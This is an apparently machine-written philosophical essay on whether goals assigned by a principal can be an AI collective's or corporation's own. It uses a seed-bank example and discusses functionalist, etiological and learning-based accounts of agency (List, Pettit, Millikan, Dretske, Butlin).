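# Whether externally assigned objectives can be an AI collective's own motivational states

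## Group agents, assigned goals and the question of whose goals they are

A group agent is a collective that itself has goals and beliefs and acts on them. Business firms are the standard example, and philosophers commonly add courts, universities, churches and states. People often say that a company wants to enter a new market or that a government believes its neighbour is bluffing. An AI collective, which consists of several AI agents organised to work together, could also be a group agent.

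Human and AI collectives usually start with a purpose that someone else wrote. A company's founders write down its purpose before the company exists, and an operator tells an AI collective what to achieve before it acts. A *principal* is the person or body outside a system that sets its objective. An *assigned objective* is a goal whose content was fixed by a principal rather than by the system that pursues it. The philosophical question is whether an assigned objective can be the collective's own goal, or whether it remains the principal's goal and the collective is only a means of reaching it.

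### What makes a group an agent

The most widely used account comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit, who set out three conditions for agency in their 2011 book on group agents. List (2021) restates them in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An agent has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It also has a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs. In List's example, he goes to the kitchen because he wants to drink tea and believes there is some there.

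*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) notes that List and Pettit treat a representation or a motivation as an attitude paired with an object, the thing towards which the agent holds the attitude. "There is tea in the kitchen" can be the object of either a belief or a wish. A principal who assigns an objective supplies an object, a statement of how things should be, but the collective may or may not hold a motivational attitude towards it.

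Many groups are not agents. List points out that ascribing agency to the people who happen to be walking down a street at a given moment explains nothing. Coordination is not enough either. Workers who strike together, or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, may share an intention and produce a joint result, but List still locates the agency in the individuals. A group agent needs an organisation through which the group as a whole forms beliefs and goals and acts on them.

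The philosopher Peter French gave an early description of how a company is organised to make decisions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises his "internal decision structure" as an organisational flow chart and a set of decision rules, which together combine the intentions and acts of individual people into a decision of the corporation.

Such a decision can differ from what the members think. Suppose a company's three directors have agreed to open a second warehouse if demand is rising, rents are fair and staff are available, and to settle each point by majority vote. One director doubts only the demand, another only the rents, and the third only the availability of staff. Each point passes by two votes to one, so the company is committed to the warehouse, although each director alone would have rejected it. List allows for extreme cases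 of this kind, in which a group holds an attitude that none of its members shares. In his view, ordinary disagreement among the members does not count against the group's agency either, as long as observers still have to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" test for agency is to treat a thing as if it had beliefs and desires and see whether that predicts its behaviour. For Dennett, to be an agent is just to pass this test. List considers passing only good evidence of agency, because he defines an agent as anything that actually meets the three conditions.

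Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a behavioural test for groups. They count a group as a collective agent when modelling its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. One of their examples is a learning program with two parts. The "actor" chooses actions that the "critic" predicts will score well, and the critic adjusts its predictions to match the reward that actually arrives. Neither part maximises the reward itself, yet one can faithfully model the pair as a single agent that does. Because anything counts as perfectly rational if every outcome satisfies its supposed goal equally, they call an agent non-trivial only if some change in how its environment works would change how it chooses.

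### How a multi-agent AI system is put together

Engineers require less of an "agent" than philosophers do. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, defines an AI agent as any prompt-and-response component of a system. The component consists of a large language model, which is a program trained to produce text, and a prompt containing standing instructions, information about the current circumstances and the task. The model can only produce text, so to do anything else it writes a call to a tool, such as a web search or a database query. The surrounding software carries out the call and can include the result in the next prompt. Such agents need not satisfy List and Pettit's conditions, either individually or as a collection.

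Most systems with several agents put one in charge. This agent, called the planner, orchestrator, manager or lead, splits the task into subtasks and assigns each to a worker by writing the worker's prompt. In the version that Weber calls planner-executor, the workers also report back, and the planner revises its plan and delegates again until it has the desired result. In other designs, no agent is in charge, and the agents divide the work by voting, by auction or by posting to a shared blackboard. Published case studies from one development platform suggest that central control was the dominant arrangement in 2025.

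A language model keeps no record from one call to the next, so a system that works for hours has to store its records outside the model. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) distinguishes private memory, which belongs to a single agent, from a shared workspace that all the agents can read and write. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an arrangement in between, where the orchestrator and the workers all write to a common store but only the orchestrator reads it, using it to reconstruct the state of the task at every step.

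Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a working example. When a user submits a question, the lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan to memory, because the software truncates the agent's context once it exceeds 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then creates subagents and gives each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The subagents search in parallel and return their findings, and the lead agent decides whether to create more. A final agent adds the citations.

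Anthropic also offers programmers a looser arrangement, described in *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. A team lead and its teammates share a task list and message one another, and a teammate that finishes one task can claim the next free one without waiting to be assigned it.

All this activity starts from the *task specification*, the instructions in which an operator tells the collective what to achieve and within what limits. It need not be technical. For an Anthropic agent team, a few sentences of ordinary English will do. (The operator's words are only one of several layers at which people set the goals of an AI system; the model's developer has shaped its behaviour in training long before.)

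Whether a group of AI agents is itself an agent or just a collection of them is partly an experimental question. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) studies groups of language models playing a simple guessing game and reports evidence that such groups can be more than aggregates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses future fully automated corporations that may have representational and motivational states distinct from those of the agents inside them.

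### What a corporate charter is

A charter is the founding document of a corporation. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, it is officially called the certificate of incorporation. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, any person or organisation can form a corporation by filing one with the state. The filer must give the corporation's name and registered office, some details of its stock, and "the nature of the business or purposes to be conducted or promoted".

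Founders can meet that last requirement by writing only that the corporation will engage in any lawful activity open to corporations, so a valid charter may contain nothing that anyone would call a goal. They can instead write a narrower purpose, and can add provisions that limit the powers of the corporation, its directors and its stockholders.

The founders do not have to stay with the corporation. Their powers may end on the day they file the certificate, in which case it names the directors who serve until the first annual meeting of stockholders. The corporation exists perpetually unless the founders set an end date. It can later amend the certificate, including to change its purposes, which the Delaware Code expressly allows.

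### One objective, two collectives

Suppose a region keeps seeds from its crops and wild plants in cold storage. Stored seeds slowly die, so their keepers have to test samples and grow fresh seed from the batches that are failing. Founders charter a company to keep 95% of the collection able to germinate, at the lowest cost. They put those words in the certificate of incorporation in place of the standard purpose clause, file it, hand the company over to a board of directors and take no further part.

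Suppose an operator gives an AI collective the same objective in the same words. A lead agent plans the work. Its workers schedule germination tests, monitor the temperature of the stores and deal with the growers. A shared memory holds the test results for every batch.

One spring, tests show that only 94% of the seed will still germinate. At the company, a manager reads the laboratory's report, compares quotes from growers and signs an order for the cheapest that will bring the figure back up. In the AI collective, one worker enters the result in the shared memory, where the lead agent reads it. Another worker gathers quotes, and the lead has the order placed with the same grower. An auditor who saw only the two sets of accounts might be unable to tell which belonged to the company and which to the collective.

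The test results are natural candidates for representational states, and each collective plainly has some capacity to act on them. It is an open question whether a motivational state of the collective connects the two. The goal "95% able to germinate, at the lowest cost" may be the object of such a state in the company or the AI collective, or it may only describe what the founders and the operator wanted.

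The company and the AI collective have the same objective, word for word, written by a principal, and the same conduct follows. They differ in many other ways. The company has human members, may outlive all its founders, and can rewrite its own purpose. The AI collective's agents run on models that a developer trained, and the collective may cease to exist when the operator closes the job.

### Having, owning and originating a goal

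The question of whether the seed target is the company's "own" goal combines at least three questions. The first is whether the company *has* the goal at all, meaning that it is in a motivational state with that target as its content. The second is whether it *owns* the goal in the stronger sense that philosophers connect with autonomy or responsibility. The third is whether the target's content *originated* with the company or with someone else.

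In human beings, having a goal, owning it and originating it do not always go together. A woman took up the violin because her mother insisted, and twenty years later she practises every day and would not want to stop. She has the goal of playing well, and most people would say she owns it too, but it originated with her mother. A man who gets up to open a window because a hypnotist has planted the wish in him briefly has that goal, but many would deny that he owns it. A smoker who is trying to quit may disown a craving that nobody assigned to him. A coach who picks a runner's target time originates a goal that the runner may or may not adopt.

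The principal, by definition, fixes the content of an assigned objective, so the seed target originated with the founders in one case and with the operator in the other. Either collective will produce lesser goals, such as testing the barley before the vetch, but these serve the assigned target. The disputed point is whether the target's origin makes any difference to having it or to owning it.

List separates having goals from owning them when he turns to responsibility. An entity that meets the three conditions for agency can properly be held responsible only if it can also make normative judgements about its choices and respond to them, has access to the information those judgements need, and has control over which option it takes. Non-human animals may be agents without meeting the first of these further requirements. The responsibility here belongs to the group itself, which the Stanford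 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) distinguishes from an aggregate of the members' individual responsibilities.

The main families of views do not all address the same one of these questions. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does in a system, not by its material or its maker. Their view concerns whether a system has a goal, and they treat the goal's origin as irrelevant to that. Etiological views also concern whether a system has a goal, but they hold that the history of selection or learning that produced a state determines whether it is a goal and which goal it is. That history is distinct from the identity of whoever wrote the objective down.

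Others tie goals to self-maintenance. Enactivists, for instance, ground agency in the biological organisation of living systems, and in the formulation Fourie reports, an agent's norms must come from its own conditions of existence. On such a view, whether a system has a purpose at all depends partly on where the purpose came from. Ownership views concern the stronger sense. Their defenders can accept that a collective has the seed target and still ask whether it acquired or endorsed the target in the right way.

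A functionalist who calls the target the AI collective's own goal and an ownership theorist who denies it may both be right, because the functionalist is talking about whether the collective has the goal and the ownership theorist about whether it owns the goal. But if a functionalist and an etiological theorist disagree about whether the collective has the goal, they cannot both be right.

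## The functionalist case that a goal's source does not matter

For a functionalist, the seed company and the AI collective can each have the 95% target as its own goal, although neither of them chose it. "Own" here means only that the collective has the goal, not that it owns it in the stronger sense. List and Pettit's work on group agency supplies most of the functionalist argument, which runs like this:

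1. A system that meets the three conditions for agency is an agent, and its goals are the contents of its motivational states.
2. Whether a system has such a state, and what the state's content is, depends only on what the state now does in the system.
3. Who fixed the content of a state is no part of what the state now does.
4. So a system can have a goal whose content someone else fixed, in the same sense in which it can have a goal that it set for itself.

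Suppose a second seed company has the same target, but its directors voted to adopt it after years of selling something else. The two companies now keep the same records, follow the same procedures, and would respond alike to any test result, price rise or power cut. If only a state's present role matters, they have the same goal, because whether the founders set it or the directors voted for it is a fact about the past.

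A goal's source can still affect how an AI collective works now. For example, the collective may be disposed to drop the seed target as soon as its operator says so. A functionalist takes this disposition into account because it is a present fact about the collective. It may show that the collective also has the goal of doing what the operator asks, and pursues the seed target for that reason. But the seed target can still be the collective's goal, just as a saleswoman who works towards a quota only because her job requires it still has the goal of meeting the quota.

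### Agents that someone built for a purpose

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes a simple robot with a single goal, to stand objects upright on a flat surface such as a table top. Its receptors continually scan the glasses, cups and bottles on the surface. When a bottle is on its side, the robot wheels over, grasps it and lifts it, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. Pettit counts the robot as an agent even though someone built it to do this. He treats an outside origin as the normal case, since on his account an agent typically brings about its results because it was "selected or designed to do so", or to follow procedures that identify its goals.

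Pettit does require "purposive flexibility", the capacity to keep pursuing a goal by different means as circumstances change. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but it copes with almost no variation except the sun's angle, so he does not count it as an agent. The robot has to handle much more variation, and can do so only because its inner states change with what it perceives and then shape what it does.

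He applies the same requirement to groups. People on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a child from the water act jointly, but nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. A corporation, church or club has procedures for working out how to pursue its purposes in new circumstances, so there is a fact, if a slightly blurred one, about what it would do.

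The people on the beach chose their goal themselves, but they are not a group agent. A corporation is a group agent, even though its founders typically establish it for purposes they have in mind. Both cases would be hard to explain if a group became an agent by setting its own goal.

### List's realism and the comparison with parents

Functionalism does not tie agency to any one material, so List distinguishes three kinds of "hardware" for it: biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in organised groups. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of an artificial intelligence, one that runs on people and procedures.

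List extends his argument from what an agent is made of to who made it. He argues that a sufficiently autonomous system is a new agent however it came about, in reply to some people's view that humans must always be responsible for what an AI system does because they design, build, own and operate it. Parents do a great deal to make their children who they are, yet an adult child is a distinct agent, and we do not normally hold the parents responsible for what the child does. List adds that some future systems may have no human designer, because they will have evolved in an artificial environment.

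The comparison shows that one agent can owe its existence and much of its character to another and still be an agent. It does less to show that an *assigned* goal can be the agent's own. Parents seldom fix the exact wording of a child's aims, and the child later acquires many others to compare them with, whereas the seed company's founders specified its target to the percentage point. To get from "the company is a distinct agent" to "the target is the company's goal", List needs the claim that a state's present role determines its content.

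He also needs agency to be real, in a sense that Dennett's account does not require. List argues for this from the practice of the social sciences. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational actors, and scholars of international relations treated the United States and the Soviet Union the same way in the Cold War. He reasons that if we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has the property, though a better theory might do without it. Physicists believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields on the same grounds.

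For Dennett, the seed target is the company's goal if treating the company as pursuing it predicts the company's behaviour well enough. List's realism also requires that something in the company encode the target and steer that behaviour. Neither view depends on who set the target. An economist can model a firm as maximising profit without knowing who first decided that it should, and Dennett holds that even human purposes are derived from natural selection.

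### A definition of agency with no author in it

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) put similar ideas into mathematical form in *Discovering Agents*, which defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. But a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

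Jørgensen and colleagues use a related definition. In their models every variable has a mechanism, which is the rule by which the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is a policy for choosing between the available actions. A utility function *U* assigns a number to every possible outcome. A mechanism is an agent with respect to *U* if, however the rest of the model works, it responds with a policy that is rational for *U*. Their main standard of rationality is best response. A policy *s* is a best response in a context *c* if no alternative policy *s′* would do better on average:

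E[*U* | *s*, *c*] ≥ E[*U* | *s′*, *c*] for every *s′*

By this definition alone, the rock would be an agent with respect to a utility function that assigns the same number to every outcome. The non-triviality condition excludes the rock by requiring at least two contexts in which the mechanism behaves differently when its immediate inputs are the same.

The learning program made up of an actor and a critic shows how a whole can meet the definition when its parts have other goals. Suppose the actor can press button A, which lights a lamp 20% of the time, or button B, which lights it 70% of the time. A reward follows 90% of the time when the lamp is lit and 10% of the time when it is dark. The critic's utility depends only on accuracy. It loses the square of the difference between its prediction and the reward, so its best prediction for each button is the average reward, which is 0.7 × 0.9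 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for B and 0.26 for A. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, so the actor presses B. If someone rewires the machine to swap the two reward rates, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to A.

| When the reward is likelier | Critic's prediction for A | Critic's prediction for B | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | 0.26 | 0.66 | B |
| Lamp dark | 0.74 | 0.34 | A |

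Together, the actor and critic always pick the button with the higher average reward, though neither maximises the reward by itself. The critic does as well by correctly predicting no reward as by correctly predicting one. The actor would follow the critic's scores even if an engineer froze them at the wrong values. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model, in which the utility is the reward, gives the same results as the two-part model, including after changes to how actions lead to states or how states lead to rewards.

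The engineers chose the reward, but the proof does not depend on that. The definition treats the utility function only as a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes, and the same rule would work equally well if evolution, a board of directors or a random number generator had produced it. Jørgensen and colleagues offer rational, goal-driven behaviour as a useful starting point and do not claim that it captures the whole philosophical concept of agency. A philosopher who thinks that goals need a certain kind of history can therefore accept the proof and still deny that the program has a goal.

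The same framework also shows that assigning an objective to every member of a group does not guarantee that the group has it. In one of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents share a utility function. Both choosing option 1 yields 2, both choosing option 0 yields 1, and choosing differently yields nothing. If each gives its best response to the other, they can get stuck on option 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent choosing for both would always take option 1, so the single-agent model is wrong about this pair. The model becomes right if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Similarly, copying the seed target into every worker's prompt does not by itself ensure that the collective pursues it.

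Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how much a group's organisation matters. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who had different preferences about pollution and voted on how much their country should produce. They then altered the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When the median vote decided, the prediction error was 88.6% lower than if they had assumed no change. When each country chose the level that was best for its citizens overall, using payments to encourage honest voting, the error was 95.0% lower. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the prediction was 9.3% worse than assuming no change.

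The citizens were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from how each country turned their preferences into a decision. This fits the functionalist view that a group's agency depends on its present organisation. However, the result comes from a simulation with deliberately simple assumptions. The simulation also tests only prediction, and a realist such as List would accept successful prediction only as evidence of agency.

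### When germination falls to 93%

The functionalist can use the seed collection as a test. Suppose the share of seed able to germinate falls from 97% to 93%, evenly across all batches. The company's founders left long ago, and the AI collective's operator sends no new instructions. If the 95% target guides either collective, that collective should act.

A collective that only followed common practice would put the seed back in the freezer at 93% germination. The genebank standard quoted in *Maize Crop specific standards* (2025), from ECPGR, a European programme for conserving crop diversity, sets the threshold for growing fresh seed at 85% of a batch's initial viability, or lower for some species. For seed that started at 97%, that means waiting until germination falls to about 82%. When nobody can estimate how fast sealed, frozen seed is declining, the standard suggests testing it every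 ten years if the species is expected to be long-lived, and at least every five years if not.

Ordering fresh seed would be only weak evidence that the collective has the goal, because a one-line rule, "below 95%, reorder", would produce the same response. Better evidence would come from how the response varied with the circumstances. The collective might first test a new sample, in case the drop was a fluke, and then look for a cause. According to FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, most crop seed stays alive longer in drier and colder storage, so the cause could be a damp store or a failing freezer. Repairing it might be cheaper than growing new seed every few years. If the usual grower's fields flooded, the collective would look for another grower. Once the figure was safely back above 95%, the collective would stop spending, because the objective is also to keep costs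 as low as possible.

One could also change only the target. If the objective had been 90%, a collective steered by it would have treated 93% as good enough and ordered no seed. If the collective orders seed at 93% under both targets, something other than the target is producing its behaviour.

It also matters who adapts. Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone alters the heater connected to a thermostat so that it cools the room. The thermostat behaves as before, so by their definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known of the change, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Similarly, if the AI collective reports 93% and does nothing until the operator writes a new prompt telling it to repair the freezer, the goal-directed system is the collective and its operator together. In the company's case, the directors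 who would give such an order are already part of the company.

Pettit asks for variation "more significant, intuitively" than the sunflower copes with, but this doesn't set an exact number of tests to pass. An AI collective that handled the flood but not the broken freezer might be a borderline case.

### The objection that a robot's desires are only a metaphor

The philosopher Herlinde Pauer-Studer denies that meeting the three conditions is enough for full agency. In *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, she accepts that beliefs and desires describe the causal mechanism of action, and that a functionalist can explain how List and Pettit's robot moves. But she does not think the robot is an agent in the full sense, and holds that we can attribute beliefs and desires to it only metaphorically.

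She distinguishes a causal story about action from a normative one. A hungry man believes that the café round the corner sells food, and he walks there. The causal story includes only his hunger, belief and walking. In the normative story, he asks whether he *should* go, since he might do better to cook something healthier at home. He weighs his hunger as a reason and forms an intention, which moves him to act. The robot only runs its program. In her view, choosing suitable means to its end does not change this, because the robot can do so without ever considering whether the end is worth pursuing.

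A functionalist can reply that this standard for having desires is too strict. If only creatures that reflect on their desires literally have them, dogs and small babies have none. Yet a dog that scratches at the door presumably wants to go out, even though it does not ask itself whether it has good reason to. List, who does not think agency requires normative judgement, points out that behavioural ecologists attribute goals to the animals they model with game theory.

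The functionalist can also point out that a metaphor can usually be replaced with a literal description without losing anything important. This may be possible for the robot, because an engineer could explain each movement from the program and the motors without mentioning beliefs. It is much harder to explain why the seed company changed growers without saying that it wanted to restore its collection and believed the first grower could not deliver. List's argument from explanation is therefore a better defense of the company's goals than of the robot's. For the robot, the functionalist has to rely on the claim that some internal state plays the role of a desire, even if that state could easily be described in other terms.

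Philosophers still dispute whether reflection is itself a functional capacity. A functionalist would say that it is, because a system that represents its own goals, compares them with other considerations and gives up those that fail the comparison still has a functional organisation, though a more complicated one than the robot's. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* rejects this, arguing that responding to reasons is a normative feature that no purely functional description captures. For example, an AI collective's lead agent can write a paragraph on whether the seed target is worth the expense, and then act on it. The functionalist would ask whether that paragraph affects what the collective does. Pauer-Studer could answer that the agent is still only running a program, even when it writes about reasons.

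But her objection does not depend on where a goal came from. She observes that people create group agents, and that an organisation's constitution, including its legal form and specific aims, gives it the "normative identity" against which it can judge its own conduct. A company that examined its seed contracts in light of its charter might satisfy her, even though its founders wrote the whole charter.

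### What makes a state about one thing and not another

The premise most open to attack is that a state's content depends only on its present role. Showing that some state steers the company does not show that the state is about *germination*. The company acts when the laboratory reports a figure below 95%. As long as the laboratory is accurate, a company whose goal is healthy seed will behave the same way as one whose goal is a healthy-looking report. More generally, as Jørgensen and colleagues note, behaviour is usually consistent with more than one utility function.

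A functionalist can look at more of what the company would do, such as whether it would have the laboratory's equipment repaired and the seed retested if it discovered that the equipment read three points too high. Only the company that cares about the seed has reason to retest. Facts like this rule out many rival descriptions of the goal, and they still concern only the company's present dispositions.

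But every real system is also disposed to make mistakes. Pettit admits that his robot may misjudge a bottle's position in certain lighting, or knock an object at the edge of the table to the floor. These are failures if the robot's goal is to stand things upright. Its goal could also be described as standing things upright in the middle of the table and knocking them off at the edge, which would make the second failure a success. This description is absurd, but it fits the robot's current dispositions better than the first. To exclude it, the functionalist has to say which dispositions express the robot's goal and which interfere with it.

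Pettit answers that an agent need only be reliable "when circumstances are normal by independent criteria", but he does not say what those criteria are. Normal circumstances cannot simply be the ones the robot meets most often, because it might spend its whole working life in a badly lit room and keep misjudging bottles there. Dennett could say that the sensible goal is the one that makes the robot's behaviour easiest to predict and understand. That is not enough for List, who thinks there is a fact about the robot's goal that good predictions only help us discover. The obvious remaining candidate is that normal lighting is the kind the builder designed the robot for, in which case the robot's goal depends partly on its past.

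## Etiological views, on which goals come from selection or learning

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) argues that we can't say what normal circumstances are without looking at the past. Millikan imagines a mouse, Amos, who is disposed to run from cats. He won't run if he is under water, short of oxygen or heated to 1,000 degrees, so his disposition holds only in normal conditions. As with Pettit's robot, these cannot simply be the usual conditions. If someone threw every other mouse into outer space, the usual conditions for mice would be those of space, where Amos would mainly be disposed to explode. Normal conditions also cannot be the best conditions for a mouse, because those include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that we have to look at the conditions in which such dispositions actually helped mice to survive.

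Etiologists look to the past to determine a state's function or goal. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, thinks that theories of this kind explain error better than their rivals. He also says that many philosophers resist them because they make the content of a present thought depend on the thinker's history.

### Proper functions

Millikan (2021) explains in *Biofunctions* that "proper" in her term "proper function" has the sense of the Latin *proprius*, "one's own". A thing can have a proper function in either of two ways.

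One way a trait can get a function is by being copied. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, and this heart exists partly as a result. Earlier hearts also made a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help hearts persist, so making it is not a function. Millikan adds that the trait must have won out over actual competitors that lacked it. Otherwise every stage of a repeating cycle would have a function, and clouds would have the function of filling rivers.

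An item can also acquire a function by derivation. If a device has the function of bringing about some result, and normally does so by producing another item, then that item has the function of bringing about the result too, even if nothing like it has ever existed. Millikan argues that human intentions have proper functions that match their contents, so whatever people make to carry out an intention acquires a function from it. A can opener built on a new principle therefore has the function of opening cans, even if it has never opened one.

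Something can have either kind of function even when it fails to perform it. A deaf ear still has the function of hearing, and a mating display can have the function of attracting a mate although most displays fail to attract one. The etiologist can therefore say that Pettit's robot makes a mistake when it knocks a bottle off the edge of the table, however regularly this happens, because its builder designed it to stand bottles up.

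### How something new can have a function

The seed target was new when the founders wrote it, and selection works only on what already exists. Millikan deals with novelty by describing functions in more general terms. A chameleon's pigment mechanism, for example, has the function of matching the skin to whatever is underneath. When the chameleon sits on something brown, the mechanism's function at that moment is to turn the skin brown.

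The honeybee's dance is a better comparison for an instruction. A bee that has found nectar dances at an angle that corresponds to the nectar's direction, and other workers fly that way. A bee may perform a dance that no bee in its lineage has performed, because there was never nectar in that direction. The new dance still has the function of sending workers in that direction, because natural selection favoured the general relation between the angle of a dance and the direction of flight, and the new dance is an instance of it.

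Learning can also give inner states their functions. A young sea otter is built to eat whatever its mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, it acquires an inner state whose derived function is to make it collect and eat sea urchins. An otter whose mother eats abalone acquires a state that makes it collect abalone instead. Roloff relies on this part of Millikan's theory in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* to answer critics who doubt that a history of selection could explain thoughts about something as recent as democracy.

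### Whether a derived function belongs to the artefact or its maker

The founders wrote the purpose clause to make the company keep 95% of its seed able to germinate, so on Millikan's theory the clause has the derived function of making the company do that. She assigns such functions to products, such as the dance and the can opener, as well as to their producers. If the can opener won't open cans, the can opener is defective, though its maker's intention may have been sound.

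But Millikan also warns against treating derived functions as new and separate ones, calling them "fragments torn from the same old relational functions". The can opener has its function only because its maker's intention had one. So an artefact's function is its own in the sense that the artefact can succeed or fail at it, but someone else's intention explains why it has that function.

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Dennett imagines a machine whose function depends even more obviously on its users. An American vending machine has a device that accepts quarters, and its owners ship it to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins have the same size, weight and metal as a quarter. The device's insides are the same in every case, but its function depends on why it is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder picked it because it can detect quarter-balboas, Dennett would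 say that detecting them is now its function, and that an American quarter would fool it. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance of a coin there means nothing.

Such a function is not yet a goal, since nobody thinks that a coin tester wants anything. A follower of Millikan has to add that some state of the company plays the part of a desire, and whether one does depends largely on how the company is organised now. The derived function then settles what the desire is for. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* would require more than this, but a functionalist unable to say which circumstances are normal could accept the addition and keep most of the rest.

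### Dretske's learning requirement

The philosopher Fred Dretske was less willing to count a maker's purposes. When a short circuit makes a doorbell ring, the ring wrongly indicates a visitor, but it counts as an error only because people installed the bell to indicate visitors. Dretske called such functions "assigned functions" and, as Dennett quotes him, thought the resulting meaning was "tainted" by the purposes of whoever assigned them. He wanted functions that a system has independently of anyone's purposes for it, and looked for them in what the system learns.

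Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's account with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. For the bird's pecking to be an action, three things must be true:

1. Some internal state of the bird is correlated with a feature of its surroundings, in this case the presence of red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly *because* the state is correlated with red pellets.

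The bird's internal state then represents red pellets, and Dretske is willing to say that the bird thinks there is one in front of it. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with the temperature and switches on the heating, but it is not an agent because an engineer made the connection. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, is not an agent either, because the connection came from evolution and not from learning by the individual plant.

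Dretske therefore has no objection to a goal that someone else had in mind first. An experimenter might make red pellets taste good and green ones bitter so that a bird will choose the red ones. The bird still learns to eat them, and eating them is the bird's action.

### Butlin on reinforcement learning and supervised learning

Patrick Butlin accepts that agency requires learning, but he thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. His counterexample is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its developers trained it by supervised learning, which means they showed it an image, compared its answer with the correct label, and adjusted its internal weights to make the correct label more likely next time. After enough training, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, AlexNet has learned to answer "panda" when the pattern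 occurs. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, but Butlin thinks it has no goal. He thinks it has the function of classifying images, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood.

He then compares AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level through reinforcement learning. DQN takes the pixels on the screen as input, chooses a move, and receives the change in the game's score as its reward. Nobody tells it which move was right. Its move also affects what appears on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's answers don't affect which picture comes next. To play well, DQN has to find moves that bring no immediate reward but lead to positions where it can get more reward later.

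DQN does this by estimating, for each situation *s* and each move *a*, how much reward will eventually follow. This estimate is *Q*(*s*, *a*). After each move, the program shifts the estimate in the direction of an error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is the best move in it, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count slightly less.

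In one game, the player starts in a room and can either pick up a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or go through a door for nothing. Behind the door is a treasure worth 10. All the estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time the program takes the treasure, the error is 10, so the estimate for the treasure rises to 5, while the estimate for the door stays at zero. The next time it goes through the door, the error for the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never rise above 1, so the program now ranks the door above the coin, although going through the door has never earned it a point.

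Butlin says such a program is sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning that it learns to produce an output because of what the output makes possible later. He proposes that a system is an agent if and only if its selective responses come from a process that includes learning and has this sensitivity. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and tend to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

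Finally, he moves from agency to goals. A feature of a system gets a function when selection or learning preserves it because of its effects, as with AlexNet's weights. But one can also explain DQN's moves by their contribution to reward over the whole game. Only the program as a whole plays the game from start to finish, so explaining the moves this way means attributing a goal to the whole program, not just a function to one of its parts.

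Butlin applies the proposal to several other systems:

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DQN after engineers stop its training | Yes | Its moves still result from the right kind of learning |
| Planner that receives a complete model of its environment from a programmer | No | It works out good moves but has learned nothing |
| Program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally no | Its choices do not change the situation it faces next |
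| Supervised copy of a reinforcement learner | No | It learned to match examples, without regard to what its outputs lead to |
| Language model trained only to predict the next word | No | During training, its outputs did not affect its later inputs |

A good enough supervised copy makes the same moves as the original in every situation, so a functionalist who looks at present dispositions has no obvious reason to treat the two differently. Butlin does treat them differently, because "the status of an entity as an agent depends on its history".

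Butlin's argument relies on the impression that DQN is an agent and AlexNet is not, which he tries to vindicate. Part of that impression may come from vocabulary. *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, a LessWrong post, warns that reinforcement learning researchers call their trained systems "agents" by convention, and recommends the neutral word "policy". The difference Butlin identifies between the two kinds of learning is still real, whatever the trained systems are called. He also says that his proposal still needs testing on animals and plants. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further, arguing that reinforcement learners which use a model to search ahead can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase.

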